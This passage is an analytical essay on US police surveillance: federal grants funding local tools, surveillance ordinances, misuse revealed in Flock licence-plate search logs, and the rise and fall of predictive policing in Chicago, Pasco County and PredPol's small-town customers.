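Crump argues that buying equipment is a way of making surveillance policy. A federal agency cannot order a city's police to watch people more closely, but it can pay for the equipment. The police then decide how to use it, without rules from the federal government or the city council. Because the same equipment can be used against terrorism and ordinary crime, money approved to fight one also changes how police handle the other.

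In Seattle, the council authorised the police to accept about $3.6 million from the Urban Areas Security Initiative to train emergency workers to deal with terrorism. The police spent about $82,500 of it on a small surveillance drone, which the authorisation did not mention. Council members learned about the drone from press reports in 2012, after an EFF lawsuit forced the federal aviation regulator to publish a list of drone operators. "We didn't even know we owned drones," council member Nick Licata recalled. Someone then pointed out that the council had approved the drones two years earlier.

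The drone could fly for about ten minutes and was too loud to spy on anyone, and Crump concedes that it barely threatened civil liberties. The San Diego case mattered more. A regional police data agency used a $418,000 Justice Department grant to develop face recognition for patrol officers, and first deployed it in 2011. The public found out in 2013, when 25 police agencies were already using it. Elected officials nominally supervised the data agency, but a committee made up almost entirely of police chiefs and other law enforcement officials held the real power.

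Elected officials in Seattle and Oakland had a chance to refuse but didn't understand what they were being asked, so "without a vote" is a slightly misleading summary. Seattle's council voted on a sum of money. In Oakland, city staff kept the council informed about a federally funded centre that would link the city's cameras and sensors, and the council still approved a step in a two-minute review. A rule that merely requires a vote would therefore not have helped much in either city.

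Crump also chose cases where journalists or campaigners had already exposed a problem, and says they cannot show how common such problems are or what causes them. The cases do show that these problems can arise under quite different forms of local government, and they undercut the Supreme Court's view that federal grants keep lines of responsibility clearer than federal orders do. In San Diego, it was unclear whether the funder, the regional body or the police forces using the tool should write the rules, and for years none of them did.

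### Do surveillance ordinances work?

In 2013 Seattle passed the first local law requiring city agencies to get council approval before deploying surveillance technology. Agencies had to explain in each request how they would collect, keep, use and share the data. About two dozen American cities and counties have since adopted similar laws. Crump was unsure whether approval would become a formality.

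Researchers have studied the wording of these ordinances more than their results, and there is no good national count of refusals. The evidence from individual cities is mixed.

Compliance was poor at first. The Stranger, a Seattle newspaper, found in 2016 that the police had bought social media monitoring software in 2014 without asking the council. Seattle passed a stricter ordinance in 2017. Young, Katell and Krafft examined it in *Municipal Surveillance Regulation and Algorithmic Accountability* (2019) and found that city employees sometimes did not recognise that a tool they were describing used algorithms or machine learning. Such errors make it hard for a council to ask good questions about the software.

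Outright refusals seem to be rare, and councils can overrule their advisers. San Diego passed an ordinance in 2022 and set up a privacy board of volunteers. In 2023 the board recommended rejecting a plan for streetlight cameras with plate readers, but the council approved the plan anyway. But councils have sometimes refused without any ordinance. In 2010 Seattle's council ordered cameras removed from the city's parks after an auditor found no evidence that they had reduced crime.

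Review has probably done more to change the terms of use. San Diego's face-recognition system originally had no written policy, and officers could apparently use it on anyone they stopped. In 2015, after a public controversy, the regional board limited its use to people who could not identify themselves and people detained on reasonable suspicion who lacked identification or seemed to be using a false one. The rules also required officers' photographs to be deleted within 24 hours. This was a real purpose limit, but it did not come from an approval ordinance, and it was adopted more than three years after deployment, when the system already had about 800 registered users.

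Voters can also undo an ordinance. In 2019, San Francisco began requiring its Board of Supervisors to approve surveillance technology, but in March 2024 voters passed a measure that lets police use a new technology for a year before submitting a policy for it. *How SF Went From Restricting Police Surveillance to Expanding It* (Sturm, 2026) traces the wider reversal. The reversal is awkward for opponents of surveillance, but it is consistent with Crump's case for local choice. Crump expects some places to choose more surveillance than others, and San Francisco's voters openly chose less scrutiny of the technology their police use.

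Cities can also turn down money. In 2026 the Justice Department offered about $300 million to between two and four cities for a programme that included policing technology, according to Police Chief Magazine's *Federal Funding Opportunities for Law Enforcement and Public Safety Agencies*. That September, *Trump Wants “Model Cities” With High-Tech Police. New Orleans Just Said “No”* (Ludwig, 2026) reported that New Orleans was the latest city to refuse. A grant that large attracts public argument on its own. The harder case is an $82,500 purchase inside a grant for something else. An ordinance is most useful there, provided it applies to each tool and not just to the total. *Cities have power over surveillance technology. They should use it* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a former police chief who advises cities to start by tracing the money.

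### The case for transfer

About half of American local police departments have fewer than ten full-time officers. These departments still handle murders, kidnappings and missing children, but they cannot develop a phone tracker or a face-recognition system themselves. If only national agencies had such tools, a victim's chances would depend partly on whether a federal agent took an interest in the case.

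The simulators did help some forces. The sheriff's office in Prince George's County, Maryland, used its new device five times within a month of installing it and caught four suspects, in cases that included a carjacking and three attempted murders. Baltimore County's police used theirs to look for 72 targets in 2015 and found 63. These are the departments' own figures, and they do not show how many suspects police would have found anyway, but they are still some evidence that the devices helped.

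Military surplus also has peaceful uses. One police chief told the Defense Logistics Agency that a surplus vehicle had run day and night during a storm to rescue stranded motorists and take people to warming shelters. In 2017, the Heritage Foundation's *Why Trump Was Right to Reverse Obama’s Policy on Military Gear* defended the programme partly on such grounds, quoting Attorney General Jeff Sessions on helmets, protective vests and rescue equipment.

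Sessions also claimed that military equipment reduces crime, and two economics papers supported this. Bove and Gavrilova found that military aid reduced street-level crime, while Harris, Park, Bruce and Murray found fewer assaults on officers, fewer complaints against them and more drug arrests. Both teams tried to account for the possibility that departments with more crime ask for more equipment. But they had to infer what each department had owned in past years from a 2014 inventory, which left out anything departments had already returned, destroyed or passed on. According to Good Authority, later inventories showed that about one in five weapons and vehicles left their departments within five years.

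Two papers published together in *Nature Human Behaviour* later re-examined the question with better records. *Counterevidence of crime-reduction effects from federal grants of military equipment* (2021) used detailed audit data, called the earlier findings "not credible" and found no evidence that the equipment reduces crime. *Police demilitarization and violent crime*, by Kenneth Lowande, used 3.8 million archived inventory records to study the Obama administration's 2015 recall of some equipment. The recall had little or no effect on violent crime or officers' safety, according to the University of Michigan's *Seizing military weapons does not increase violent crime nor risk police safety*. The flaws in the earlier data also undermine studies that blame military equipment for making police more violent.

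The later work is clearly stronger, and it removes crime reduction as a general justification for the programme, though a particular vehicle could still be useful in a flood. It mainly covers weapons and vehicles and includes almost nothing on surveillance tools, for which the evidence is much thinner. Crump cites a 2008 evaluation of San Francisco's street cameras, which found a substantial fall in theft and no effect on violent crime.

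## What do licence-plate search logs show?

Phone trackers and face searches left few records that outsiders could read. Flock Safety's software logs searches of its plate-reader data, and campaigners have obtained millions of the entries under public-records laws. Plate readers are therefore the best-measured case of downward migration, though there are large gaps in what can be learned from the logs.

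### How a search works

Plate readers reached the United States in 1998. *EFF's State Legislative Agenda to End ALPR Mass Surveillance* (Schwartz and Alajaji, 2026) argues that AI and national data sharing have since transformed them. A Flock camera photographs every passing car. Software reads the plate, identifies the make and colour, and picks out details such as a roof rack or a broken window. The results go into a central database with the time and place, and departments can in many cases keep them for 30 days.

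An officer can look up a plate to see where the car has been, or put it on a "hot list" and get an alert when the car next passes a camera. Officers can also search by a vehicle's description. Police in Tempe, Arizona, apparently searched 425 camera networks for any red vehicle on the road during a certain period (EFF, 2025).

A network here means one customer's cameras. *Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), a study of Washington State by human rights researchers at UWCHR, explains the sharing settings. A police department can keep its data to itself, share it with named agencies, or open it to agencies in its state, within a set distance or nationwide. Most departments choose to share broadly, according to EFF. Shops and neighbourhood associations can pass their data to the police automatically, but Flock says they cannot search police cameras.

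Before searching Flock's software, an officer states why in a box called the *reason field*. The software does not require a warrant. Each department can read two monthly *audit logs*, one of its own officers' searches and one of outsiders' searches of its cameras. Until December 2025, both logs listed the user, the plate, the reason, any case number and the number of networks searched. Neither included the search results.

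Often a user only has to type a few words before a search, and any later check depends on somebody reading the log. Some departments have never read theirs. The city of Sedro-Woolley told UWCHR that it had no audit logs to release because it had never run the reports.

### What officers typed

EFF assembled records of more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies, dating from December 2024 to October 2025. More than 50 agencies ran hundreds of searches connected with protests, and police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, ran at least 38 of them. Officers often gave only "protest" as the reason, which does not show whether they were investigating a crime or recording who attended. Some searches were meant to protect protesters. Police in Wichita, Kansas, ran 22 after a tip that someone planned to cause harm during the protests.

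Hundreds of searches out of 12 million is less than 0.01 per cent, but that figure includes only searches where the officer typed "protest" or something like it.

EFF's analysis of minor uses, published in May 2026, found a much higher share in Buford, where residency checks made up more than half of all searches by the school police from January 2025 and three-quarters in the first three months of 2026. Some of these searches covered more than 5,800 networks across the country, although they were meant to check whether a family lived in one small school district.

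Such uses seem less frequent elsewhere. Officers at 26 agencies ran searches over noise complaints, and some of these searches covered 6,500 networks. Five agencies logged a total of 22 searches and gave reasons such as "employment" or "pre employment background".

The log can also make a search look worse than it was. Police in Davidson, North Carolina, logged one search as "Employment Background". Their chief told EFF that this was a "poor choice of words" and that the officer was investigating a possible breach of a protective order, which a background check had turned up. Police in Delhi Township, who had searched for pupils' cars, said they would change how they document such searches.

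### What nobody can calculate

Nobody can work out what share of all searches is trivial, because many of the logged reasons are too vague. About 20 per cent of the searches in EFF's 2025 analysis, or roughly 2.4 million, gave reasons such as "investigation", "suspect" or "query", which don't show whether a search concerned a murder or an officer's spouse.

Some departments' entries are vaguer still. *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) reports on 230,000 searches in Norfolk, Virginia, over two years. It was published by the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm that is suing the city over its cameras. Three entries, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of the searches. "Stolen" at least suggests a car theft. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" without anyone noticing.

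A precise reason does not show how serious a case is, either. Border Patrol agents ran seven searches on one motorist, citing "assault on agent" and the federal statute on assaulting or impeding officers. According to EFF, the man had raised his middle finger at Border Patrol vehicles and then allegedly slowed in front of one, forcing it to brake hard. Prosecutors charged him. Someone reading only the log would probably imagine a more violent crime.

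The number of searches also does not reliably indicate how many people were affected, since an officer may run the same plate hundreds of times. A better estimate would require comparing a random sample of searches with their case files, which only the police hold.

### Searches across state lines

Washington State bars its police from spending local resources on civil immigration enforcement. The University of Washington Center for Human Rights (UWCHR) found that Border Patrol had still searched the cameras of at least 17 agencies there in 2025, and that ten of those agencies had never explicitly agreed to share with it. The searches ran from at least May to August, and the reasons entered for some were as vague as "targeting".

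Flock said that Border Patrol had been part of a pilot programme and that it had "communicated poorly" about it. Flock paused the agency's access, labelled federal users separately and removed them from the statewide and nationwide sharing options. UWCHR could not establish whether the ten departments had unknowingly given Border Patrol access by ticking a box for national searches, or whether Flock had given the agency access to their data without asking them.

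Removing Border Patrol's account did not stop local officers from searching on behalf of immigration agents. The news site 404 Media exposed this practice in May 2025, after officers typed search reasons such as "ICE", the federal immigration enforcement agency. Some states allow their police to help immigration agents, but a national search by an officer in one of those states also covers cameras in states that forbid such help. EFF adds that some local police have lent federal agents their logins, so the log names the officer instead of the agent who searched.

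On 9 May 2025, an officer at the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, searched about 83,000 licence-plate cameras for a woman and gave the reason as "had an abortion, search for female". The search included cameras in Yakima and Prosser, in Washington State, where abortion is legal. The sheriff said at the time that her family feared she would bleed to death. Later reporting showed that officials had considered charging her, and the Institute for Justice says an abusive partner asked for the search.

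Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, responded that how police use the data is "a local decision. Not my decision, and not Flock's decision." That fairly describes a department searching its own cameras, but it fits a national search badly. Prosser's police had agreed to a sharing setting, but the officer in Texas, not anyone in Prosser, decided to use its cameras to find this woman.

### Officers who tracked partners

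The Institute for Justice's database listed 197 incidents by September 2026, many involving officers who looked up partners or former partners. A police chief in Georgia tracked an ex-girlfriend and her teenage daughter about 600 times. In Lufkin, Texas, an officer allegedly searched for an ex-girlfriend and people she knew more than 10,000 times, and a grand jury indicted the officer on 100 felony counts. An Idaho sheriff looked up his wife's car hundreds of times. The state's attorney general concluded that this was not a crime, but the sheriff retired early.

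These cases differ from Buford's because no employer approved of them. They are also hard to describe as creep, since an officer stalking an ex-partner can hardly mistake that for police work. They are still relevant because the tool gave thousands of officers the ability to track someone's car across the country with almost no prior check.

The total of 197 includes both proven cases and allegations, along with cases of cameras misreading plates and a few involving other companies' systems. When a department fires five officers, the database counts five incidents. One entry is EFF's own finding about protests. The total is small for thousands of agencies, but it depends on how hard anyone has looked. More than 80 entries are dated July to September 2026, and many of those mention an audit, so part of the surge is probably due to departments reading their logs for the first time.

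Before that, officers' misuse could go undetected for a long time. One officer in Haines City, Florida, allegedly searched for an estranged wife's car more than 700 times over 22 months. In several places, an investigation began only after a reporter or an ex-partner asked questions. The logs had already recorded the searches, and counting searches per plate would have identified the worst cases.

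### Do the cameras solve crimes?

Police departments defend the cameras mainly as a way to find stolen cars, violent suspects and missing people. The cameras clearly help in some cases, since a car's route can lead officers to a suspect when they have little other evidence. It is much less clear how often this happens. In 2024 Flock claimed that police solve about 10 per cent of reported crime in the United States with its technology. An academic who had overseen the research later told 404 Media that the police data were too varied and incomplete for meaningful statistical analysis.

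The logs don't show how often plate readers help solve cases, because they leave out the results of searches. Even a count of solved cases in which officers had used a plate reader would include many that they would have solved without it.

Mistakes are easier to document. *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (Smalley, 2026) reports a city inspector general's finding that in two months Los Angeles police investigated 161 car owners whose vehicles Flock had wrongly flagged as stolen. In Florida, a woman spent 13 days in jail because her car was the same model as one police were looking for.

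A department could stop searching licence plates over noise and school places without losing any of the murder cases, so the value of the serious uses is a weak defence of the minor ones. The logs don't settle whether a city should keep its cameras.

### Flock changes the log

Late in 2025, Flock replaced the free-text reason field with a list of approved reasons. Officers can no longer enter "la la la la", and auditors can count searches by category. But most of the uses described above were exposed by what officers typed in the free-text field, such as "protest", "ICE" and "had an abortion", and a list of crimes offers nothing as revealing. A Buford officer could presumably pick "fraud". EFF expects officers to use the list to hide dubious searches, and some surely will, but even an honest officer would now leave less for an outsider to find.

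In December 2025 Flock went further and removed details from the logs that show a department who has searched its cameras. Van Pelt, who writes for a campaign site that lets drivers check whether their plates appear in released logs, quotes the company's email to customers in *Flock Decides Cops Can't Be Trusted with Cop Data* (2025). According to the email, the logs would no longer include the officer's name, the plate, the vehicle description or any free-text reason. Six months earlier, Langley had promised that every search and its reason would stay "permanently in the audit trail of every agency whose camera was included".

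Flock said the cut would protect active investigations and officers' safety. A suspect who finds their plate in a published log does learn that the police are looking for them, and innocent drivers also have reason not to want their plates published. But Flock could have kept such details out of public releases and still shown them to the police departments that own the cameras. It could also have given each officer a code number, so that a reader could see one officer searching for the same car 2,000 times without learning who the officer or the car's owner was. According to van Pelt, Flock's public portals carried such codes until the company replaced them with the word "redacted".

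The cut weakened oversight of searches by outside agencies, though a department should still be able to check its own officers. A police chief in Prosser looking for another abortion search would now see only that a Texas agency had used the city's cameras, perhaps with a case number, and would have no particular reason to ask about it. Drivers have also lost a way to find out about searches for their own plates. An officer in Berkeley, Illinois, resigned during an investigation that began when someone found their own plate on van Pelt's site.

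Flock announced new controls on 13 August 2026, after a summer of arrests (Duffy, 2026, *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns*). They include mandatory case numbers and automatic review of abnormal searches (KFYI, 2026, *Flock Announces New Safety Features After Police Misuse*). Critics doubt that these controls are enough.

These controls should help against stalking, because thousands of searches for one car do look abnormal. A case number also gives an auditor something to check, provided that someone compares it with a real case. They would do much less about Buford, where the school district supported the searches and could easily open a case for each family. Software that looks for unusual behaviour will tend to miss a misuse that has become routine. (How far automated auditing can go is a question for later.)

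### The response in 2026

Secure Justice, an anti-surveillance group, counted 214 cities and counties that had dropped Flock since 2021, 90 of them in August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Cities are dropping Flock's surveillance cameras at a record pace* (2026). These 214 are still a small fraction of Flock's customers.

Fort Wayne, Indiana, voted 8 to 0 in August to stop using Flock's licence-plate readers (Green, 2026, *Fort Wayne City Council rejects Flock camera contract*). Columbia, Missouri, voted 5 to 2 in November not to renew its contract (Matos, 2026, *Columbia City Council votes not to renew contract with Flock Safety*). Columbus, Ohio, will let its contract lapse on 25 December (Focal News, 2026, *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract*).

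San Diego's ordinance did not stop the city council from approving the cameras in 2023 against the advice of its own privacy board. On 16 November 2026, the council voted unanimously to end the contract. PANA's *San Diego City Council votes to end Flock contract* (2026) links the timing of the vote to a report that an officer may have used the cameras to track a victim of domestic violence.

Ending a contract with Flock does not always end the use of plate readers. Some departments have switched to a competitor. Los Angeles announced in July that it would not renew its contract, but was still negotiating with Flock in September. The main dispute was over who owns the data.

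On 28 August 2026, the governor of Texas stopped state agencies from spending public money on Flock cameras, though cities can still spend their own. Just afterwards, the Texas Tribune reported that one state agency had quietly put $30 million from a car insurance tax into the cameras. On 31 August, Florida's transport department barred all plate readers from state highways. Neither measure limits what the police may use the remaining cameras for.

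Virginia took that approach with a law, in force since July 2025, that limits plate readers to criminal investigations, cases involving missing or endangered people or human trafficking, and alerts about wanted people and stolen vehicles or plates. It rules out routine checks on job applicants. A school residency check might still be allowed if the officer suspects fraud. Britain's reform after Poole left the same gap. After an internal review, Henrico County ended its fire marshals' access because state law did not permit them to use the system.

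Purpose limits work poorly once police have pooled their data. Minnesota allows the use of plate data only in criminal cases, but agencies from other states searched data from cameras in Twin Cities suburbs for civil immigration enforcement. Illinois had a similar problem with federal border officers. Outside agencies ran more than 1.6 million searches of San Francisco's data, some for immigration purposes that California law forbids. A state can punish its own police for misusing plate data, but it has little power over a sheriff in another state, so a purpose limit also needs a limit on sharing. Other states are still debating what to do. News From The States' *Bipartisan legislative proposals would limit the use of Flock cameras in Pa* (2026), published in August, describes three Pennsylvania bills that ranged from a ban on fixed cameras to stiffer penalties for unauthorised access.

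A federal judge has questioned whether police can search the network without a warrant. A deputy had looked up a car because it had a California plate, and the judge threw out the resulting evidence (Constantin, 2026, *US judge rules a warrantless Flock search was unconstitutional*). *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (Reason, 2026) reports that the judge called the system "a type of indiscriminate mass surveillance". Flock expects a higher court to overturn the ruling. If it stands and other courts follow it, a judge's approval would replace the reason field as the main check before a search, and Buford's routine checks would be very hard to justify.

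*Bipartisan Push in Congress to Rein In License Plate Cameras* (Focal News, 2026) reports that Congress is considering at least nine bills on plate readers. *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced* (Smalley, 2026) describes the two that have drawn the most attention. A bill from Republican senator Josh Hawley would require written approval before each search, regular audits by supervisors and deletion of data after 10 days. It would also exempt driver data from public-records requests. That would protect drivers' privacy, but depending on the final wording, it could also block access to the logs that exposed these uses.

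The other bill, from Bernie Sanders, Jeff Merkley and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, would ban federal use of plate readers and deny federal funding to states that deploy them. The ACLU argues that only a ban would protect people fully. Congress has not passed any of these bills. Most recently, two House subcommittees held a joint hearing on 2 December 2026. In *Watching the Watchers*, the privacy group EPIC took the hearing as a sign that Congress is ready to act.

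## What became of predictive policing's narrow target lists?

Predictive policing uses past records to estimate where crime will happen next, or who will be involved in it. American police forces began using it in the early 2010s to deal with burglary, car theft and shootings. Several dropped it within about ten years.

### How the forecasts work

A place forecast ranks small areas by how likely a crime is there during the next shift. The best-known version came from academics who adapted a model of earthquake aftershocks and founded a company, PredPol, to sell it. The model divides a city into boxes 150 metres square. Each box has a background rate of crime, estimated from the past 365 days. Each new crime then raises the rate in its box for a while, as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. Mohler, Short and colleagues (2015), in *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing*,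 write the expected rate of crime in box n at time t as:

λₙ(t) = μₙ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μₙ is the background rate, and the sum runs over every earlier crime in the box, where tᵢ is the time of each crime. θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω controls how fast the effect fades. The software updates these values daily, ranks the boxes and gives officers a map of the top 20.

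Chicago's first score for ranking people, which the Illinois Institute of Technology built for the city's police, estimated who was likely to be murdered. It counted each person's links to homicide victims through shared arrests. A man had a first-degree link if someone arrested with him later died by homicide, and a second-degree link if someone arrested with him had also been arrested with a later victim. The formula added up five years of links and gave recent ones more weight, and each extra link raised the score by more than the last. It gave some people odds thousands of times those of the general public, probably because of the curve's shape, so the designers capped the score at "500+".

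### Chicago's list

In March 2013 the Chicago police put 426 people on the Strategic Subject List. The list was supposed to include the 20 highest scorers from each of the 22 police districts, plus anyone who scored 500 or more. Headquarters staff then adjusted the names using their own intelligence, so the 426 were not simply the people with the highest scores.

The department let district commanders decide what to do with the names. Most told officers to visit the people listed or approach them when they saw them. In *Predictions put into practice*, an evaluation by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) found so little direction that they wondered whether to call the effort a prevention strategy.

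The department would not let RAND choose at random who went on the list, so the evaluators compared listed people with unlisted people who had similar scores, ages and arrest histories, using statistical weights to make the groups as alike as possible. They also looked at the city's monthly homicide count, which fell by about four after the list appeared. But they found similar falls when they set the list's start date several months earlier in their model, so the decline had begun before the list was introduced.

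Three of the 426 people on the list were among Chicago's 405 homicide victims over the following year, a death rate of 0.7 per cent, about 233 times the rate for residents with no criminal record. People on the list were therefore in unusual danger, but more than 99 per cent of them survived the year, and 402 of the victims were not on it. The university later reported that 29 per cent of the top 400 people in a newer version were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That is a much better result, though it counts shooters as well as victims and covers a longer period.

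Being on the list made no measurable difference to a person's chance of being shot or killed. It made them 2.88 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, although this figure rests on nine arrests among listed people and five in the matched group. The police's explanation was that officers looked through the list for suspects after a shooting. If that is right, a list of likely victims had partly become a list of suspects within a year, with no change in the software or in who used it.

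By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score. This figure is not comparable with the earlier 426, which counted people chosen for police attention. RAND's data for the pilot already covered 873,281 people with arrest records and included risk scores, though only 17,754 of them had any link to a homicide victim. Later versions differed by scoring everyone arrested in the previous four years, whether or not violence was involved, and by letting any officer look up the result. Outsiders could not tell how many people the police were acting on. Upturn (2017), a research group, listed the guesses as 426, 1,400 or 30,000.

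The uses of the scores also multiplied. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found scores used in a programme that offered people social services, in another that sought tougher prosecution of repeat offenders, and in the city's anti-gang strategy. From March 2015, officers also wrote scores into arrest reports. According to KSL's *Chicago police end effort to predict gun offenders, victims*, police used the scores to pick people for targeted busts. Several senior officers nonetheless told the inspector general that the scores were only for the social services programme.

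Outside agencies had access to the scores, although senior staff also said that none did. The county sheriff signed an agreement to receive scores in 2015, prosecutors sometimes got them with case records, and the mayor's office sometimes got them in emails about shootings. Staff at these agencies said they had received no guidelines on using the scores, and the police did not monitor how they used them.

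The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019, so much of what these people were reading was out of date. Someone arrested for the first time in 2017 had no score. Neither did a person who had been shot but never arrested, because the police gave identification numbers only to people they arrested. The calculation treated an arrest that ended in acquittal like one that ended in conviction. One district commander thought about 95 per cent of people with scores were gang members or associates, but the department's data showed that 16.3 per cent were confirmed members.

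The police shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal grant expired. The grants had totalled $3.8 million. The department had no plan to pay for the work itself and had never obtained the model from the university.

### Pasco County's home visits

Chris Nocco became sheriff of Pasco County, Florida, in 2011 with a plan to stop crime before it happened. His office built its list from arrest histories, unspecified intelligence and analysts' own decisions, according to the Tampa Bay Times' *Targeted, Part One*. A court petition published by the Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights group, says the criteria also included appearing in a police report as a victim or witness. About 1,800 people could be in the pool at one time. The office chose 100 of them as "prolific offenders" and kept them in the programme for at least two years.

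*Targeted* (McGrory and Bedi, 2020) found that the programme had singled out almost 1,000 people in five years, at least one in ten of them children. Deputies checked on people on the list more than 12,500 times, often at their homes. They wrote citations for long grass, missing house numbers, unvaccinated pets and dark car windows. One father, Robert Jones, told FOX 13 News (*Pasco Sheriff’s Office settles lawsuit over controversial data-driven policing program*) that deputies came to his house hundreds of times in a year and arrested his son 16 times. He said they also arrested him six times, including once over the grass and once over the house number.

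Pasco deputies used citations for minor matters, such as the state of a lawn, to put pressure on families. One former deputy described the instruction as "Make their lives miserable until they move or sue." Another boasted in a performance review of helping to get people evicted from 13 addresses. The programme's stated purpose remained serious, and minor rules gave deputies a reason to keep returning to people's homes, whereas in Buford's plate searches the minor matter was the real purpose.

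Bedi and McGrory (2020) reported in *Targeted* that the office had also gone beyond criminal records and searched thousands of pupils' education and child-welfare records. Experts the reporters consulted called this highly unusual, and many considered it a clear misuse of confidential data.

The sheriff's office defended the programme as a way to connect repeat offenders with help, and credited it with reducing crime. The Tampa Bay Times replied that property crime had fallen across the Tampa Bay area. In the newspaper's *Read the Pasco Sheriff's Office response to our investigation*, the office answered that neighbouring forces used the same philosophy, so the regional fall supported its case. This claim is hard to test without a similar area where police did no such checks, and it doesn't explain how ticketing someone for long grass would prevent burglary.

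Four residents sued in March 2021. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Taylor v. Nocco* records that the judge dismissed their equal-protection claim and that mediation failed in 2022. In 2023 the sheriff's office told the court that it was phasing out the list, according to Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program to Settle Lawsuit* (2024). The office settled in December 2024, just before trial.

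*Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024) gives the settlement terms as the plaintiffs' lawyers at the Institute for Justice describe them. The sheriff admitted that the checks had gone beyond the ordinary freedom to knock on someone's door, interfered with family relationships and violated due process. He promised never to revive the programme, and a federal court can enforce that promise. The plaintiffs received $105,000 from a risk fund run by the state's sheriffs' association, according to 101.5 The Vibe's *Pasco County Sheriff’s Office Settles Predictive Policing Case*.

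### PredPol in small towns

PredPol released its software in 2011, and its founders tested the underlying model in three divisions of the Los Angeles police and two of the police in Kent, England. Each day the model and a human crime analyst separately chose boxes on a map. In Los Angeles, a random draw then decided which map officers received, and the officers did not know whether it came from the model or the analyst.

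The model predicted where crimes would happen more accurately than the analysts did. In the Southwest division of Los Angeles, on days when officers were not using the map being tested, the model's boxes contained 4.7 per cent of burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, and the analyst's contained 2.1 per cent. Random boxes would have contained about 1 per cent.

The evidence that the model reduced crime is weaker. Mohler and colleagues estimated that patrols in its boxes cut crime by 7.4 per cent, but only compared with no directed patrol. They found no significant effect for the analysts' boxes, but the difference between the two estimates was well within the margin of error. In the Foothill division, police recorded 346 crimes over 62 days with the model's maps and 347 over 62 days with the analyst's. The time officers spent in the boxes was also not randomly assigned. On busy days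 officers have less free time and there may be more crime, which would make patrols look more effective than they are.

Two of the paper's authors had founded PredPol and three more sat on its advisory board, as the paper disclosed. The other two worked for the police forces in the trials. Saunders and colleagues cite an earlier trial of a different forecasting programme. That trial found no reduction in property crime compared with ordinary hotspot policing, though it may have been too small to detect one.

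The software then spread beyond large cities. The Markup (2021), a news organisation, found PredPol's forecasts on an unsecured server and analysed 5.9 million of them, for 38 American police agencies. These ranged from Los Angeles to Jacksonville, Texas, a town with only 13 small census districts. Other customers in the files included private security firms. One user was trying to predict oil theft in a Venezuelan oil field, and another was trying to predict protests in Bahrain.

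PredPol advised police not to forecast drug offences, because arrests for them depend so much on where officers choose to look. Four agencies forecast them anyway, and three forecast sexual assaults, also against the company's advice. The police in Grass Valley, California, combined assaults and weapons offences with commercial burglaries and car accidents in a single forecast. The company's chief executive told The Markup that adding other types of event was "up to them" (*Crime Prediction Software Promised to Be Free of Biases*, 2021). The police in Piscataway, New Jersey, were one of the four agencies that forecast drug crime, and their chief did not recall receiving the advice.

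PredPol's software predicted crime most often in poorer neighbourhoods with more Black and Latino residents. The company replied that its forecasts followed reported crime and protected the people most at risk. That could be true as well, but victims do not report crime at equal rates. PredPol's founders had acknowledged in a 2018 paper that such forecasts can send police back to areas they already watch, producing more arrests and then more forecasts. It is much less clear that officers followed the forecasts. In the 11 places that supplied arrest records, arrest rates in the forecast areas were about the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day.

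The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) independently checked 23,631 forecasts from 2018, using data from Plainfield, New Jersey. Fewer than one in 200 matched a reported crime of the right type, time and place. This headline figure is the share of boxes in which a crime occurred, so it can't be compared directly with the founders' 4.7 per cent, which is the share of crimes that fell inside the boxes.

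| Test | Share of crimes that fell inside boxes | Share of boxes with a matching crime |
|---|---|---|
| Founders, Southwest Los Angeles, 2012–13 | 4.7% | about 1% at most |
| The Markup, Plainfield, 2018 | 10% (34 of 336) | under 0.5% |

The founders did not publish the 1 per cent figure, which is calculated from 46 correctly forecast crimes and about 4,680 boxes over 117 days. Even in its developers' own trial, the software sent officers to about a hundred boxes for every crime it forecast correctly, because serious crime is rare in any one block on any one shift. Plainfield's 10 per cent is not really better than Los Angeles's 4.7 per cent, because Plainfield is a small city, where the boxes cover more of the ground, and The Markup used slightly larger boxes to give the software the benefit of the doubt. The Markup judged the forecasts slightly better than throwing darts at a map.

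Plainfield paid $20,500 for its first year of the software, and a police captain told The Markup that officers hardly used it, if at all (*Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes*, 2023). In Elgin, Illinois, officers thought they could make similar predictions from experience. When the department complained, the company warned that its product might not work well in places with little crime, which included many of the towns it was selling to.

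### Why the programmes ended

Chicago kept its list for three years after RAND's 2016 evaluation found poor results. The police responded to the evaluation by saying that they had already moved on to version five, which nobody had evaluated. The list ended much closer to the end of the grant than to the evaluation, so funding may have mattered more than the results. But the inspector general was also investigating by then, and the department may have had other reasons.

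In Pasco the lawsuit was clearly decisive, and the accuracy of the forecasts had little to do with the outcome. Even a perfect forecast would not have entitled deputies to harass a teenager's parents. The families could sue because deputies had come to their doors and, in at least one recorded case, had told a mother that her son was on the list. Someone whom police stopped inside a PredPol box would probably never find out about the prediction. Defence lawyers and prosecutors told The Markup that they knew of no cases in which the software had played a part.

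PredPol, which renamed itself Geolitica in 2021, closed at the end of 2023. Its customers had been leaving for years, I suspect more because the software wasn't useful enough than because of scandal.

Officers can use a plate reader to find out where a suspect's car was last night, whereas PredPol's maps directed them to spend their spare time on blocks that they often knew already. None of the departments that The Markup asked could name an arrest that had resulted from PredPol, and few police chiefs will fight a city council to keep a tool with so little evident benefit.

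The set of users changed less in these person-based programmes than with plate readers. Pasco's list stayed with the sheriff's office, while the pressure on families grew. Chicago's scores reached prosecutors, an elected sheriff and the mayor's office, none of which is obviously less accountable than the police. The larger change was in whom the police scored and how they used the scores. PredPol spread in the more familiar way, through sales to small departments and private firms.

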